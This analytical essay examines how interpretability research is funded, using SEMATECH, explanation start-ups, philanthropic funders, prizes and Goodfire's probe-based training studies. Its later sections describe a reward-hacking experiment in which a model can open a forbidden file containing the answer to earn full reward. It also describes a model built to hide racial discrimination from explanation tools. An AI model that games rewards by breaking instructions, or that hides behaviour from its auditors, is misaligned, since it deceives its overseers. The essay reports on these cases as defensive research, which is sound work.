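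The chip industry also shows how concentrated a mature market for tools can become. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at over 85% of the market for chip-design software. SemiWiki puts the largest supplier's average share within a single product category at 67%. The leader has an advantage because engineers don't like to relearn a complicated program and because it can spend more than its rivals on improving its product.

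Siemens entered the chip-design software business by buying Mentor Graphics, which had nearly failed in the early 1990s after a new version of its software arrived late and ran slowly. Calibre, a program that checks whether a chip design meets a factory's rules, helped Mentor recover. The major chip factories adopted Calibre, which gave their customers a good reason to use it too. An interpretability company might gain a similar position if auditors or hosting companies settled on its tool.

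But chip toolmakers sell to many customers. If four AI developers each provided a quarter of a toolmaker's revenue, any of them could demand a lower price by threatening to build its own tools. Goodfire reportedly stayed independent partly to sell to several developers, but even if all of them bought its tools, it would still depend heavily on each one.

### How chipmakers pooled their research

American chipmakers responded to Japanese competition by funding some research together. In 1982, Intel's co-founder Robert Noyce and other executives created the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a non-profit that pays for university research with money from its members and the government. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation calls it the first high-tech research consortium. Under its usual terms, a university that makes an invention with this money gives every member a free, non-exclusive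 licence to use it, so no member can keep it from the others. An interpretability consortium could copy this arrangement, and developers wouldn't have to share unreleased models if the universities worked on open ones.

SEMATECH, which 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987, was a much closer collaboration. It worked on manufacturing methods and equipment at its own facility in Austin, Texas. The Department of Defense paid just under half of its budget of about $200 million a year. Each member owed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*).

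| Member's yearly chip sales | Yearly dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% |

Small companies objected to SEMATECH's dues and to sending their best engineers to Austin for a year or more. Members supplied about 220 of the consortium's 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each. Executives at several member companies said technology spread most easily through such personal contact.

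SEMATECH's ownership rules originally favoured its members, who had exclusive use of the consortium's knowledge for two years. After that, other American companies could license it for a small royalty. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH dropped both restrictions after non-members and equipment makers protested, but members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else.

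About 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. SEMATECH also began to rely more on outside suppliers. In 1991 it put about $130 million of its $233 million budget into projects with equipment makers, up from under $30 million two years earlier. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had given up developing better manufacturing processes to hand out cash to these companies. If AI developers formed a similar consortium, it could become an important customer for companies like Goodfire, but some members might resent paying for a supplier's growth.

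### Saved duplication or lost effort?

Economists Irwin and Klenow tried to find out how SEMATECH had affected its members' total research spending, including their dues. They used accounts from 71 American companies between 1970 and 1993, including six members. Their model was roughly

research share = a × last year's share + b × membership + other effects,

where the research share is research and development spending as a percentage of sales. The other effects allow for lasting differences between companies, for their ages and for good and bad years in the industry. The estimates of b ranged from about −1.0 to −1.8 percentage points.

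In 1991, the members in the sample sold $20.7 billion of products. A drop of 1.4 points would mean that they spent

1.4% × $20.7 billion ≈ $290 million

less on research than they would have spent without SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow round this to $300 million, about 9% of what all the companies in the sample would otherwise have spent. Members hadn't actually reduced their research share. It rose from an average of 10.5% before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but the average for non-members rose from 7.4% to 11.3%.

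Irwin and Klenow think SEMATECH's members avoided duplicating one another's work. Suppose 14 companies would each spend $2 million testing the same new machine. If SEMATECH tests it once for $2 million and shares the results, they save $26 million in total. Irwin and Klenow argue that companies already have a good reason to share such costs, so the savings don't justify a government subsidy. They would have found a subsidy easier to defend if SEMATECH had led members to spend more on research that also benefits other companies. Reason magazine used their paper in *No Thanks For Sharing* to dispute the government's view that SEMATECH had succeeded.

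The same $300 million could also represent lost effort. Fourteen teams testing a machine in different ways might find faults that a single team would miss, and a company might rely on the consortium for work that the consortium does badly or not at all. To distinguish lost effort from avoided duplication, economists would need to know how much the members learned as well as how much they spent. Irwin and Klenow looked at productivity, but it varied too much from year to year to settle the question.

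The estimate is also shaky. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang re-ran the analysis using some of the original data and found that two sets of results had been printed under each other's headings. One estimate, printed as a drop of about one percentage point, came out at about a hundredth of a point, though another stayed at about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies didn't make or design chips. Using data on more companies and years, they concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced members' spending somewhat, but the uncertainty remained large.

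They also point out that sharing can lead companies to do more research. Suppose two companies each need $6 million of preliminary work before they can start a $4 million project that will earn $8 million. Neither will spend $10 million to earn $8 million. If they share the preliminary work, each pays $3 million for it and $4 million for its own project, so both projects become profitable. Interpretability requires preliminary work of this kind, such as writing software to collect activations from very large models. A consortium that paid for this work once might encourage more companies to study their models.

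Flamm and Wang find the members' behaviour more convincing than any of the estimates. After federal funding ended in 1996, the remaining members contributed more to SEMATECH than they had before, so they evidently thought it was worth the money.

Pooling research to avoid duplication would be riskier in interpretability than in chipmaking. Chipmakers knew roughly what they wanted, including thinner circuit lines and fewer faulty chips, while interpretability researchers still disagree about which methods work. If the large AI developers had pooled their budgets in early 2024, they might well have put most of the money into sparse autoencoders, leaving fewer people free to test simpler alternatives. A consortium of AI developers would probably do best to share software, computing and test models with known flaws, and let its members choose their own methods.

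### The AI Safety Fund

AI developers already have a joint fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023, and set up the AI Safety Fund that October with several philanthropic donors. The fund has just over $10 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. SEMATECH spent about twenty times as much each year, before allowing for inflation.

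SEMATECH's members also wanted to improve their own manufacturing, while the fund gives grants to independent researchers, mainly for testing models and reducing risks to the public. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Their projects include tests of biological and cyber risks. No project title mentions interpretability, and Apollo Research's grant is for building "black box" scheming monitors, which don't need a model's activations. The average grant was a little over $450,000, enough for about half a year's work by one interpretability researcher at $1 million a year. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

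Under SEMATECH's rules, OpenAI would owe the maximum of $15 million every year, more than the fund's announced size. The four founders together would owe $60 million a year, enough for 60 interpretability researchers. They could easily afford this, but they lack some of the chipmakers' motives. American chipmakers were losing sales to Japanese competitors and had a government willing to match their dues. The leading AI developers compete mainly with one another, so each might worry that a shared tool would help a rival more than itself.

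### Companies that sold explanations

In the 2010s, start-ups began to sell software that explained the decisions of machine-learning models. Banks were obvious customers because American law has required lenders since the 1970s to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which is difficult if a complicated model made the decision. In 2022, the federal consumer regulator said that lenders must give these reasons however complex their models are.

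Researchers soon released two free methods that met much of this need. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues released LIME, which makes many small changes to an applicant's details, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model for similar applicants. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee released SHAP, which assigns each fact about an applicant a share of the difference between that applicant's score and the average score.

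Suppose the average score is 60. When the model takes account of an applicant's low income alone, the score is 50. With the missed payments alone it is 40, and with both it is 20. Adding income first lowers the score by 10, while adding it second lowers it by 20, so SHAP averages the two:

income: (−10 − 20) ÷ 2 = −15
missed payments: (−20 − 30) ÷ 2 = −25

Together these account for the whole 40-point drop, and the bank can give missed payments as the main reason. Neither method requires understanding the model's internal workings.

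A bank's own engineers could install both methods for free, so start-ups had to sell convenience, record-keeping and support, which large cloud providers could also offer. Google added explanations to its machine-learning service in 2019, and in 2020 Amazon released a tool that uses a version of SHAP. A bank that already ran its models on one of these services had less reason to sign a contract with a start-up.

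The start-ups moved towards general monitoring. TruEra, which began in about 2019, eventually described its product as combining monitoring, finding the causes of problems, and explanation. It had raised around $43 million by May 2024, when the data company Snowflake bought its platform for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). TruEra's three founders joined Snowflake, which presented the technology as a way to detect false statements, bias and toxic language. Snowflake later built it into a monitoring product that measures, for example, response time and the relevance of answers. It also promised to keep TruEra's free tool, TruLens, open source, and has since confirmed this.

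Fiddler, a Californian start-up founded in 2018, also began with explanations. In 2025 it was still independent and was selling monitoring and safety filters for language models as well.

Both companies probably moved to monitoring because it gives customers a reason to pay every month. A bank may need only a standard explanation for each rejection, but it always wants to know whether its model has stopped working properly. Goodfire's monitor on Baseten moves in the same direction. If Goodfire follows TruEra's path, a larger company may buy it and use its technology mainly for monitoring. That could be good for customers, but Goodfire has raised almost five times as much as TruEra had, so its investors would need a much higher price.

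The comparison is too pessimistic about tools that read a model's activations, which might detect deception that LIME and SHAP miss. Those two methods can be fooled because they rely only on a model's outputs. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race, but not on the artificial inputs these methods use, so the explanations didn't reveal the discrimination. A customer who fears deception therefore has a reason to pay for a tool that reads activations, but a lender that only needs an acceptable explanation for a rejection letter doesn't.

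The need for white-box access also keeps out many competitors. Anyone who could send inputs to a bank's model could run LIME, but a probe requires the model's activations. AI developers could still include interpretability tools in the price of their models, and Baseten could become Goodfire's competitor as well as its sales channel.

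## Would a market supply enough interpretability research, and who pays for the rest?

The start-ups that sold explanations to banks moved towards monitoring because customers would pay for it every month. Some people who work on AI safety think this commercial pressure is healthy, since it steers researchers towards tools that somebody will use. But economists have warned since about 1960 that markets fund too little research, especially basic research. A detector for personal data has buyers, but a study of how models represent ideas may have none, even if later detectors depend on it.

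### Products that make AI safer and earn a profit

Marius Hobbhahn published *The case for AGI safety products* when Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation. He argues that some products can make AGI (artificial general intelligence) safer and also earn a profit. By AGI he means systems able to carry out a safety research project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He includes interpretability tools among these products and gives Goodfire as the example.

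Hobbhahn's argument depends on whether a company learns anything from its commercial work about the dangers it really cares about. He expects the first AGI to be a scaled-up version of today's models, so he thinks many present tools will carry over. He also thinks some ordinary problems resemble the dangerous ones. Few businesses would pay to learn whether a model is scheming against its developer, but many will pay to stop it from leaking private data, and engineers who have built a well-calibrated monitor for leaks could adapt it to look for scheming. A company with many customers also sees enough failures to improve the monitor quickly.

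An interpretability company could spend years perfecting leak detectors and learn little about hidden aims, because leaks are much easier to check for than scheming. Hobbhahn accepts that a product is a distraction if too little of the work carries over. He considers monitoring the most promising case but says nobody has yet verified it in practice.

He had already warned, in his comment on Ho's list, that a safety company might drift towards whatever sells. He now calls this "getting pulled sideways", for example from safety tests to more profitable tests of capability. He argues that founders who care about catastrophic risk are more likely to resist this than founders who only want profit, and that the second group would build worse safety tools. This is reasonable, but he also lists motivated reasoning as a danger for people like himself, so good intentions are a weak safeguard. One reader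 was less worried, arguing that successful start-ups often change direction at least once, so a company could first build whatever sells and then return to safety with more money and a larger team.

Critics of commercial safety work often cite OpenAI. According to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and had dropped "safely" from its mission statement by 2024, the year about half of its safety researchers left. A commenter gave Anthropic as a counterexample, since it kept its safeguards when the American government demanded their removal and a $200 million contract was at stake. Both companies earn their money from models, so neither is a close comparison for a company that sells tools.

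Hobbhahn thinks theoretical research and most work on AI governance belong in non-profits, because a company without an obvious product would have to change what it works on to survive. He also suggests that a funder could pay for six months of exploration, and the money would become an investment in the researchers' company if they found a product or a donation if they didn't.

### Are customers better judges than grant-makers?

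Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes make a broader case for start-ups in an essay for BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. They call revenue "a reality check" because a company that builds something nobody wants runs out of money, while researchers who live on grants can spend years on the wrong problem if they keep persuading funders and colleagues that it matters. They add that a manager can approve the purchase of a safety tool without believing in catastrophic risk, and that governments can require companies to use such tools once they are available to buy. Mawby is building a safety company himself, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

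The history of sparse autoencoders only partly supports this argument. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had no customers, but its own experiments led it to lose confidence in the tool after about a year. Goodfire had customers for its autoencoder platform, Ember, and stopped featuring it about as quickly, for reasons that aren't public. A good experiment can evidently provide feedback about as fast as a market does, if researchers choose to run it.

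*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes Kat Woods's objection that customers usually want to improve their own lives, not the world, so speed doesn't help a company if they pull it in the wrong direction. A bank that buys a monitor, for example, wants to protect its own accounts and has little reason to pay more to prevent failures that would mostly hurt people outside the bank. Mawby and Landes agree that markets are terrible at pricing safety, but they reply that grants distort research too, by rewarding conference papers and proposals that please funders. They add that a bankrupt company is at least a visible failure. It is, but bankruptcy shows only that too few people bought the product. An excellent test for deceptive models could fail commercially because no developer wanted to know the result.

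Geoff Ralston, who runs a venture fund for safety start-ups, compares AI safety with cybersecurity in *How profits can drive AI safety*. He describes cybersecurity as a $300 billion industry that lets the internet economy grow by making it trustworthy. Ralston benefits if people believe this comparison, but he also says that purely commercial solutions are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human survival, and that these need public investment and sustained research.

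### Will successful founders pay for more safety work?

Mawby and Landes also argue that one company's success can lead to more safety work, because founders and early employees who become rich can finance other projects. In the $5 billion sale of Goodfire considered earlier, founders and staff would have received about $2.8 billion. If they had given away a tenth of that, their $280 million would have exceeded the $168 million that the largest funder in the field committed in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

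No such sale has happened, and waiting for one has disadvantages. Coefficient Giving argues that an organisation gains more from money today than from money in two years, because it needs time to hire and plan. A researcher who starts a company to donate in 2032 may also have different priorities by then. The best reply is that the company can do useful research in the meantime, even if its founders never donate.

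That reply assumes the company adds to the field. Mawby and Landes make the same assumption when they answer the complaint that companies keep their methods secret. They say the research would otherwise not happen, provided that companies bring in new people instead of hiring them away from non-profits. It is doubtful that interpretability companies can do this in the short run. Several of Goodfire's researchers came from Apollo, and if the world had fewer than 150 full-time specialists in 2025, a new company could hardly avoid hiring them from other organizations. Higher salaries should eventually persuade more people to train for the work.

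### Why companies do too little research

Suppose that a research project costs 10 and is worth 30 to everyone who can use the results. Society would gain 20. But a company compares the cost with its own share of the benefit:

at 20%, 0.20 × 30 = 6, which is less than 10;
at 40%, 0.40 × 30 = 12, which is more than 10.

The company pays for the project only in the second case, although the research is equally valuable in both. The difference is its appropriability.

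Richard Nelson made the classic argument about basic research in a 1959 paper. Kenneth Arrow extended it to invention in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) and gave two further reasons for underinvestment. The first is that research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large company can partly insure itself by running many small projects, which helps explain why AI developers can afford interpretability teams. The second is that information costs little or nothing to reuse, so any price above the cost of passing it on excludes some people who could have benefited.

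Secrecy can therefore give a company a reason to fund research while keeping others from benefiting. If the company gets its 12 by hiding the results and everyone else gets nothing, society's net gain is only 2. If a public body paid the 10 instead, chose equally good projects and published the results, the net gain would be 20.

Arrow also noticed that information is hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. If Goodfire discovered why a developer's model cheats on tests, it might have to reveal the cause to prove that the discovery is valuable, and the developer's engineers could then fix the problem themselves. One solution is to sell effort instead of answers. Arrow compared research contracts with professional services, where the seller promises its best judgement and not a particular result. Goodfire's research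 engagements work much like this.

Markets underfund basic research most, because its main use is in further research, and it is hard to charge every later researcher who builds on an idea. In 2023 the funding platform Manifund gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, then an idea for a game about naming neurons, and $25,000 to an independent researcher, Joseph Bloom. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia became free infrastructure that Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use for interpretability research. It also reports that Bloom released SAE Lens, a free library for sparse autoencoders, and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope.

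Together, the two grants would have paid a researcher earning $300,000 a year for about five weeks. Some of the richest companies in the world benefited from them without paying. Manifund chose these grants as examples because they went well, so they don't show what an average grant achieves. Some of the benefit also depends on sparse autoencoders, which have proved less useful than researchers hoped. Still, an investor probably could not have earned a return on either grant without restricting access to the tools that made it worthwhile.

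Spillovers can encourage research as well as discourage it. A company often needs its own researchers to understand and use what others publish, so a rival's paper can make an in-house team more valuable. This may be one reason Google and Anthropic both employ interpretability researchers, even though each could read the other's results for free.

Nelson later revised part of his argument in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006). He objected to treating universities merely as a fix for market failure, since they have their own traditions and ways of advancing science. He had also learned that much basic research begins with a practical puzzle. But he still thought universities and public laboratories were generally better places for basic research than companies, because they were more used to publishing everything.

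Garber and Romer point out in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research* that governments can respond with subsidies or with stronger property rights. A patent could raise a company's share from 20% to 40% and make the project in the example profitable. However, Nelson warns against patents on scientific findings, because progress depends on many people trying different approaches, and a patent holder can keep rivals from trying theirs. This warning fits interpretability well, since researchers still disagree even about which parts of a network to study. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing research, reviews serious theoretical objections to subsidies but concludes that markets would spend too little on science and technology without government help.

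### Would fewer, larger developers do more?

If five equal developers share the 30 in the example, each gets 6 and none will pay 10 for the research. If two of them merge, the new company gets 12 and will pay for it. Concentration can therefore increase research, because a company with more of the market keeps more of the benefit. Nelson's 1959 paper gave a related reason to expect more basic research from companies with many lines of business. A discovery can turn out to be useful almost anywhere, and these companies are more likely to have a use for it.

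Arrow argued the opposite, that a secure monopolist has less to gain from an invention. Suppose running a model costs $60 per unit of use, and a cheaper safety filter would cut this to $50. At a price of p dollars, customers buy 100 − p units.

If many developers compete, the price is about $60 and customers buy 40 units. An independent inventor can charge the developers up to $10 a unit for the filter and earn

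40 × $10 = $400.

A monopolist would already be charging $80, the price at which its profit is highest, and selling 20 units for a profit of $400. With the filter, its best price is $75. It then sells 25 units and earns $25 on each, or $625 in total. The filter has increased its profit by only

$625 − $400 = $225.

If the research costs $300, the inventor has a reason to do it but the monopolist doesn't, because the monopolist sells fewer units and so saves less from a lower cost per unit.

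Arrow left copying out of this comparison. If developers could copy half of what they would otherwise license, the inventor would earn $200, less than the monopolist's gain of $225. In this example, the inventor has the stronger incentive only if he can collect more than about 56% (225 ÷ 400) of the possible royalties. Arrow recognised that the only reason to expect more invention from a monopolist was that it could capture more of an invention's value.

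Few of today's interpretability methods would pass the 56% test, because any engineer with access to a model's activations can build a probe by following a published paper. That favours large developers. These developers also have competitors close behind, and Arrow considered a temporary lead closer to competition than to monopoly if newcomers could challenge it. A few large rivals may therefore be a fairly good market for research that makes models cheaper or more reliable.

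But a merger gives a company a larger share only of the benefits that go to developers. If 25 of the 30 would go to members of the public who avoid an accident, even a company that owned the whole industry would gain only 5, so it would not spend 10 on the research. Legal liability for the accident or government funding for the research could change that.

### Outsiders need the developers' permission

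Having few suppliers also affects who can do the research. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (March 2025), Bau, McGrath and colleagues complained that Meta was the only large American developer releasing big models openly. OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, but outside researchers couldn't study their activations, so they worked on R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Goodfire's 2026 study of reward hacking likewise used three Chinese models.

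A developer that controls access can also set the terms. Suppose an independent company would earn 12 from research that costs 10, but the developer demands half of the 12 in return for access. The remaining 6 wouldn't cover the cost, so the company abandons the project. The developer could have the same effect by insisting on owning the results or forbidding the company to use them for other customers.

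Open models remove this obstacle, and researchers can check one another's work on them. But they are a poor substitute for studying a particular closed model. A probe trained on R1 won't work on Claude, and the tendency it detects may not exist in Claude. Anyone can also strip the safeguards from an open model, so some developers have a good safety reason, as well as a commercial one, not to release their weights.

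The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, offers a compromise in which researchers send their code to the machines that run the model, and the weights stay there. The code can read or change the model's activations, while the model's owner can monitor the work and limit how much data leaves. Such limits needn't prevent useful research. Storing one layer's activations for a billion tokens can take 16 terabytes, but a researcher who trains a simple probe on those machines needs to export only a few thousand numbers.

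Bau and colleagues want the American government to develop a common standard for such access. David Bau, who directs NDIF, would gain from it, as would his co-authors who are chief scientists at Goodfire and Transluce. They also present the proposal as a way to beat China, which may be effective in Washington but has little to do with whether the system works. NDIF is technically promising, but it can't make developers connect their best models.

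### Does an independent company spread knowledge better?

A company that serves several developers could pay for research that none of them would do alone. If four developers would each gain 6 from a method that costs 10 to develop, none has a reason to develop it. An independent company could charge each of them 4 and collect 16, so it would make a profit of 6 and each developer would gain 2. If each developer would gain 12 from the method, all four might do the same work separately, at a total cost of 40 rather than 10.

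In practice, the developers would limit what the company could pass on. Goodfire couldn't tell Google what it learned about an unreleased OpenAI model. General skills are harder to keep from spreading. Arrow pointed out that using information tends to reveal it and that people take it with them when they change jobs. An engineer who has debugged training at one developer will probably do it better at the next, even without repeating any secrets.

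In-house teams have less to lose by sharing their work than companies that sell interpretability tools. Google doesn't sell autoencoders, so it lost little by giving away Gemma Scope, and both Google and Anthropic have published how their probes work. A toolmaker that published everything might have nothing left to sell. Goodfire has released some of its tools for free, but it has to weigh each release against possible sales.

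An independent company is therefore likely to be better at bringing working tools to paying developers, while in-house teams have so far been better placed to share ideas with everyone else. Donor funding has allowed Neuronpedia to do some of both, since competing developers use it and students can too.

### Who pays when there is no buyer

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2025 and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

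The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for the main private funders.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
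| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Including the smaller funders on the list, the total rises from roughly $550 million to almost $1.8 billion. These figures are rough because the bulletin's number for Coefficient Giving in 2025 counts a different set of grants and is higher than the funder's own, the estimate for Longview doubles a half-year total, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives to another.

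None of these totals shows how much goes to interpretability. If a tenth of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion went to it, that $100 million would fund 100 researchers at $1 million each, including computing.

BlueDot Impact puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, almost 350 times the bulletin's total for that year. Very little of the venture money went to safety, so the comparison understates the importance of charity. Apart's earlier essay, *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, made a similar comparison. A reader objected that the commercial total also included work on reliability, monitoring and interpretability, and Apart accepted the point.

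The gap disappears when the comparison is with interpretability companies. Goodfire raised $150 million in its largest round, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for a single non-profit, Resolution. Resolution does mathematical and experimental research on alignment, only part of which is interpretability. It has merged with Timaeus, which studies how a network's internal structure develops during training. Unlike a venture-backed company, Resolution doesn't have to earn its funder a financial return. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, so Mawby and Landes's claim that venture capital moves faster than charity is also less true than it was.

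Coefficient Giving now says it is short of staff, not money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grant-maker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money usually goes unspent for another year. A commenter who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was unconvinced, and said that five organisations, including Apollo and METR, could each use another $10 million well. Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other sources, some would spend the extra money less well than the alternatives, and others are waiting for somebody to review them.

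More than half of the money forecast in the bulletin for 2026 comes from this one funder, so researchers it turns down have few alternatives of similar size. The field has already lost a funder, the FTX Future Fund, which gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months of 2022 and then closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

New donors may reduce this dependence, though much of their money will come from AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* expects more donations to follow Anthropic's stock-market listing. Mawby and Landes may therefore prove right about recycled capital, but so far it comes mostly from companies that build the models. A foundation whose wealth depends on one developer's share price may be uncomfortable funding research that could delay that developer's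 next release.

### Governments and mixed budgets

Public programmes are much smaller. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's university research, awarded $9 million in 2024 to build NDIF. In their paper, Bau and colleagues asked for sustained funding and for computers reserved for interpretability research.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research in general. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million. Its first 60 grants would average £450,000 if they used all the money. Its partners include Anthropic and Amazon as well as public bodies. The whole programme is worth less than a quarter of the grant to Resolution. A government could afford far more, but it would have to justify spending the money on this rather than on hospitals and schools.

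Some non-profits combine grants with paid work. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, an appeal to donors, says that earned revenue provides about 20% of the laboratory's funding and that it hopes to turn this into a sustainable business. Donations would then help pay for work in the public interest when customers want something else. The arrangement gives Transluce some of the feedback that BlueDot Impact recommends without making it depend on any sale. It can afford to refuse a developer's fee, as it did for the OpenAI pilot, but refusing would be much harder if contracts made up 80% of its income.

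FAR.AI, another non-profit research laboratory, instead reduces its funding risk by relying on several donors. It secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

### Prizes and promises to buy

A grant pays for effort, so the funder bears the loss if the research fails, whereas a prize pays only for success. Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described a military version of a prize in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps announced roughly what kind of aircraft it wanted. Companies built prototypes with their own money, the Air Corps flew them, and the winner received a production contract.

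Once developing an aircraft cost $500 million or more, companies could no longer take that risk. The Air Force began to choose from drawings and pay the winner's costs. Companies then had an incentive to promise too much, and the winner no longer had a competitor. Hitch thought some way of sharing the risk might solve this.

The same difficulty would limit prizes for interpretability. If a team has to spend $20 million for a one-in-four chance of winning, the prize must be at least $80 million for the attempt to break even on average. The team must also be able to survive losing $20 million, which favours large developers and companies with venture money. A funder can reduce the risk by paying some of the money in advance. Resolution's grant is split in a similar way, with $108 million guaranteed and $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, rather than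 on what it discovers.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a stated price, if it meets a stated standard. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to raise the price manufacturers would receive for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. The vaccines were already close to completion, so the promise did more to expand production than to encourage new science.

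A government could make a similar promise for audits. It might agree to buy 50 audits at $1 million each from the first company whose tool finds 80% of the hidden aims that researchers have planted in test models and wrongly flags no more than 5% of clean ones. A start-up could use that promise to show investors that being first to succeed would bring at least $50 million in sales. The government would pay nothing if every tool failed. It would have to keep the test models secret and replace them often, or companies would build tools that found only those aims. It would also have to get white-box access to the real models.

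Manifund would like to reward people who backed good research early. In an impact market, a donor who pays for a project receives something like a share in its results, and a later funder can buy that share if the project succeeds. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) uses the example of Timaeus, which began as a six-month project with $143,000 from Manifund's grant-makers in August 2023 and received several larger grants before it joined Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the first grant had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, or 53 times its original amount.

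That figure measures how much later funders were willing to give. It doesn't show that Timaeus's research works, just as Goodfire's valuation doesn't show that its tools work. An impact market would need somebody to judge the research results directly, which may take many years for basic research.

Prizes and purchase commitments also require a funder to describe success in advance. Nelson came to think that economists, himself included, had underestimated how uncertain research is, because researchers often can't imagine the path their work will take. A funder can write a contract for a detector of planted flaws, but probably not for a better idea of what the basic parts of a neural network are, so someone has to pay for that work before knowing what it will produce.

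## Does selling interpretability change what is studied and published?

Money can also distort the interpretability research that does get funded. A company might choose problems whose solutions it can sell, exaggerate its results, or withhold findings a competitor could use. Goodfire is a good company to check for these problems because interpretability is its whole business and it published a lot in 2026.

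### Training a model to make fewer things up

In interpretability-guided training, researchers train a probe to recognise an unwanted property, such as making false claims. The model then attempts a task many times, and the probe scores each attempt. A training program combines that score with any other reward and adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. After enough rounds, the model should show less of the unwanted property.

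*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applied this to hallucinations. The researchers, all at Goodfire, had Google's open model Gemma 3 12B write long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, picked out the claims and checked them on the web, and the researchers trained probes on the results. One probe learned to locate claims and another to predict which were false. Whenever the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores were part of the reward, along with Gemma's own ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic.

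The finished system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma. This reduction requires running the probes after training and using them to select the best of 32 drafts of each correction. Out of every 100 hallucinations, training prevented 10, and the system retracted or corrected another 13. Another 35 were avoided because inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of its answer more cautious.

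The same monitoring and inserted corrections produced a reduction of roughly 31% in the original Gemma, without any training. Training and the extra drafts therefore added about 27 points, and a customer who used the new weights without the probes would get only the 10% reduction.

The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it hadn't simply learned to say less. Its scores on nine of ten standard tests stayed within about a point of the original model's, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini also graded the final results, so the evaluation could have missed any mistake that Gemini makes consistently, although the team checked samples by hand.

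The commercial attraction is the price. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the team estimates that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. This cost comparison doesn't show how far hallucinations would have fallen if Gemini had supplied the rewards.

### Training a model not to cheat

In November, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, turned to cheating. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, number puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. The exact number was in a second file, which the model was told not to open. A correct answer on attempt n earned

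r = 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ n,

so a model that peeked could collect the full reward of 1 immediately.

The researchers recorded M, the highest reading of a cheating probe during each run, and compared it with the other runs in a group of 32:

s = (M − average M) ÷ standard deviation of M.

At full strength, the new reward was r − 0.4s. Suppose one run peeks and succeeds at once, with s = 1.5, while another solves the puzzle honestly on the second attempt, with s = −0.5. The peeking run's reward falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and the honest run's rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so training now favours the honest run.

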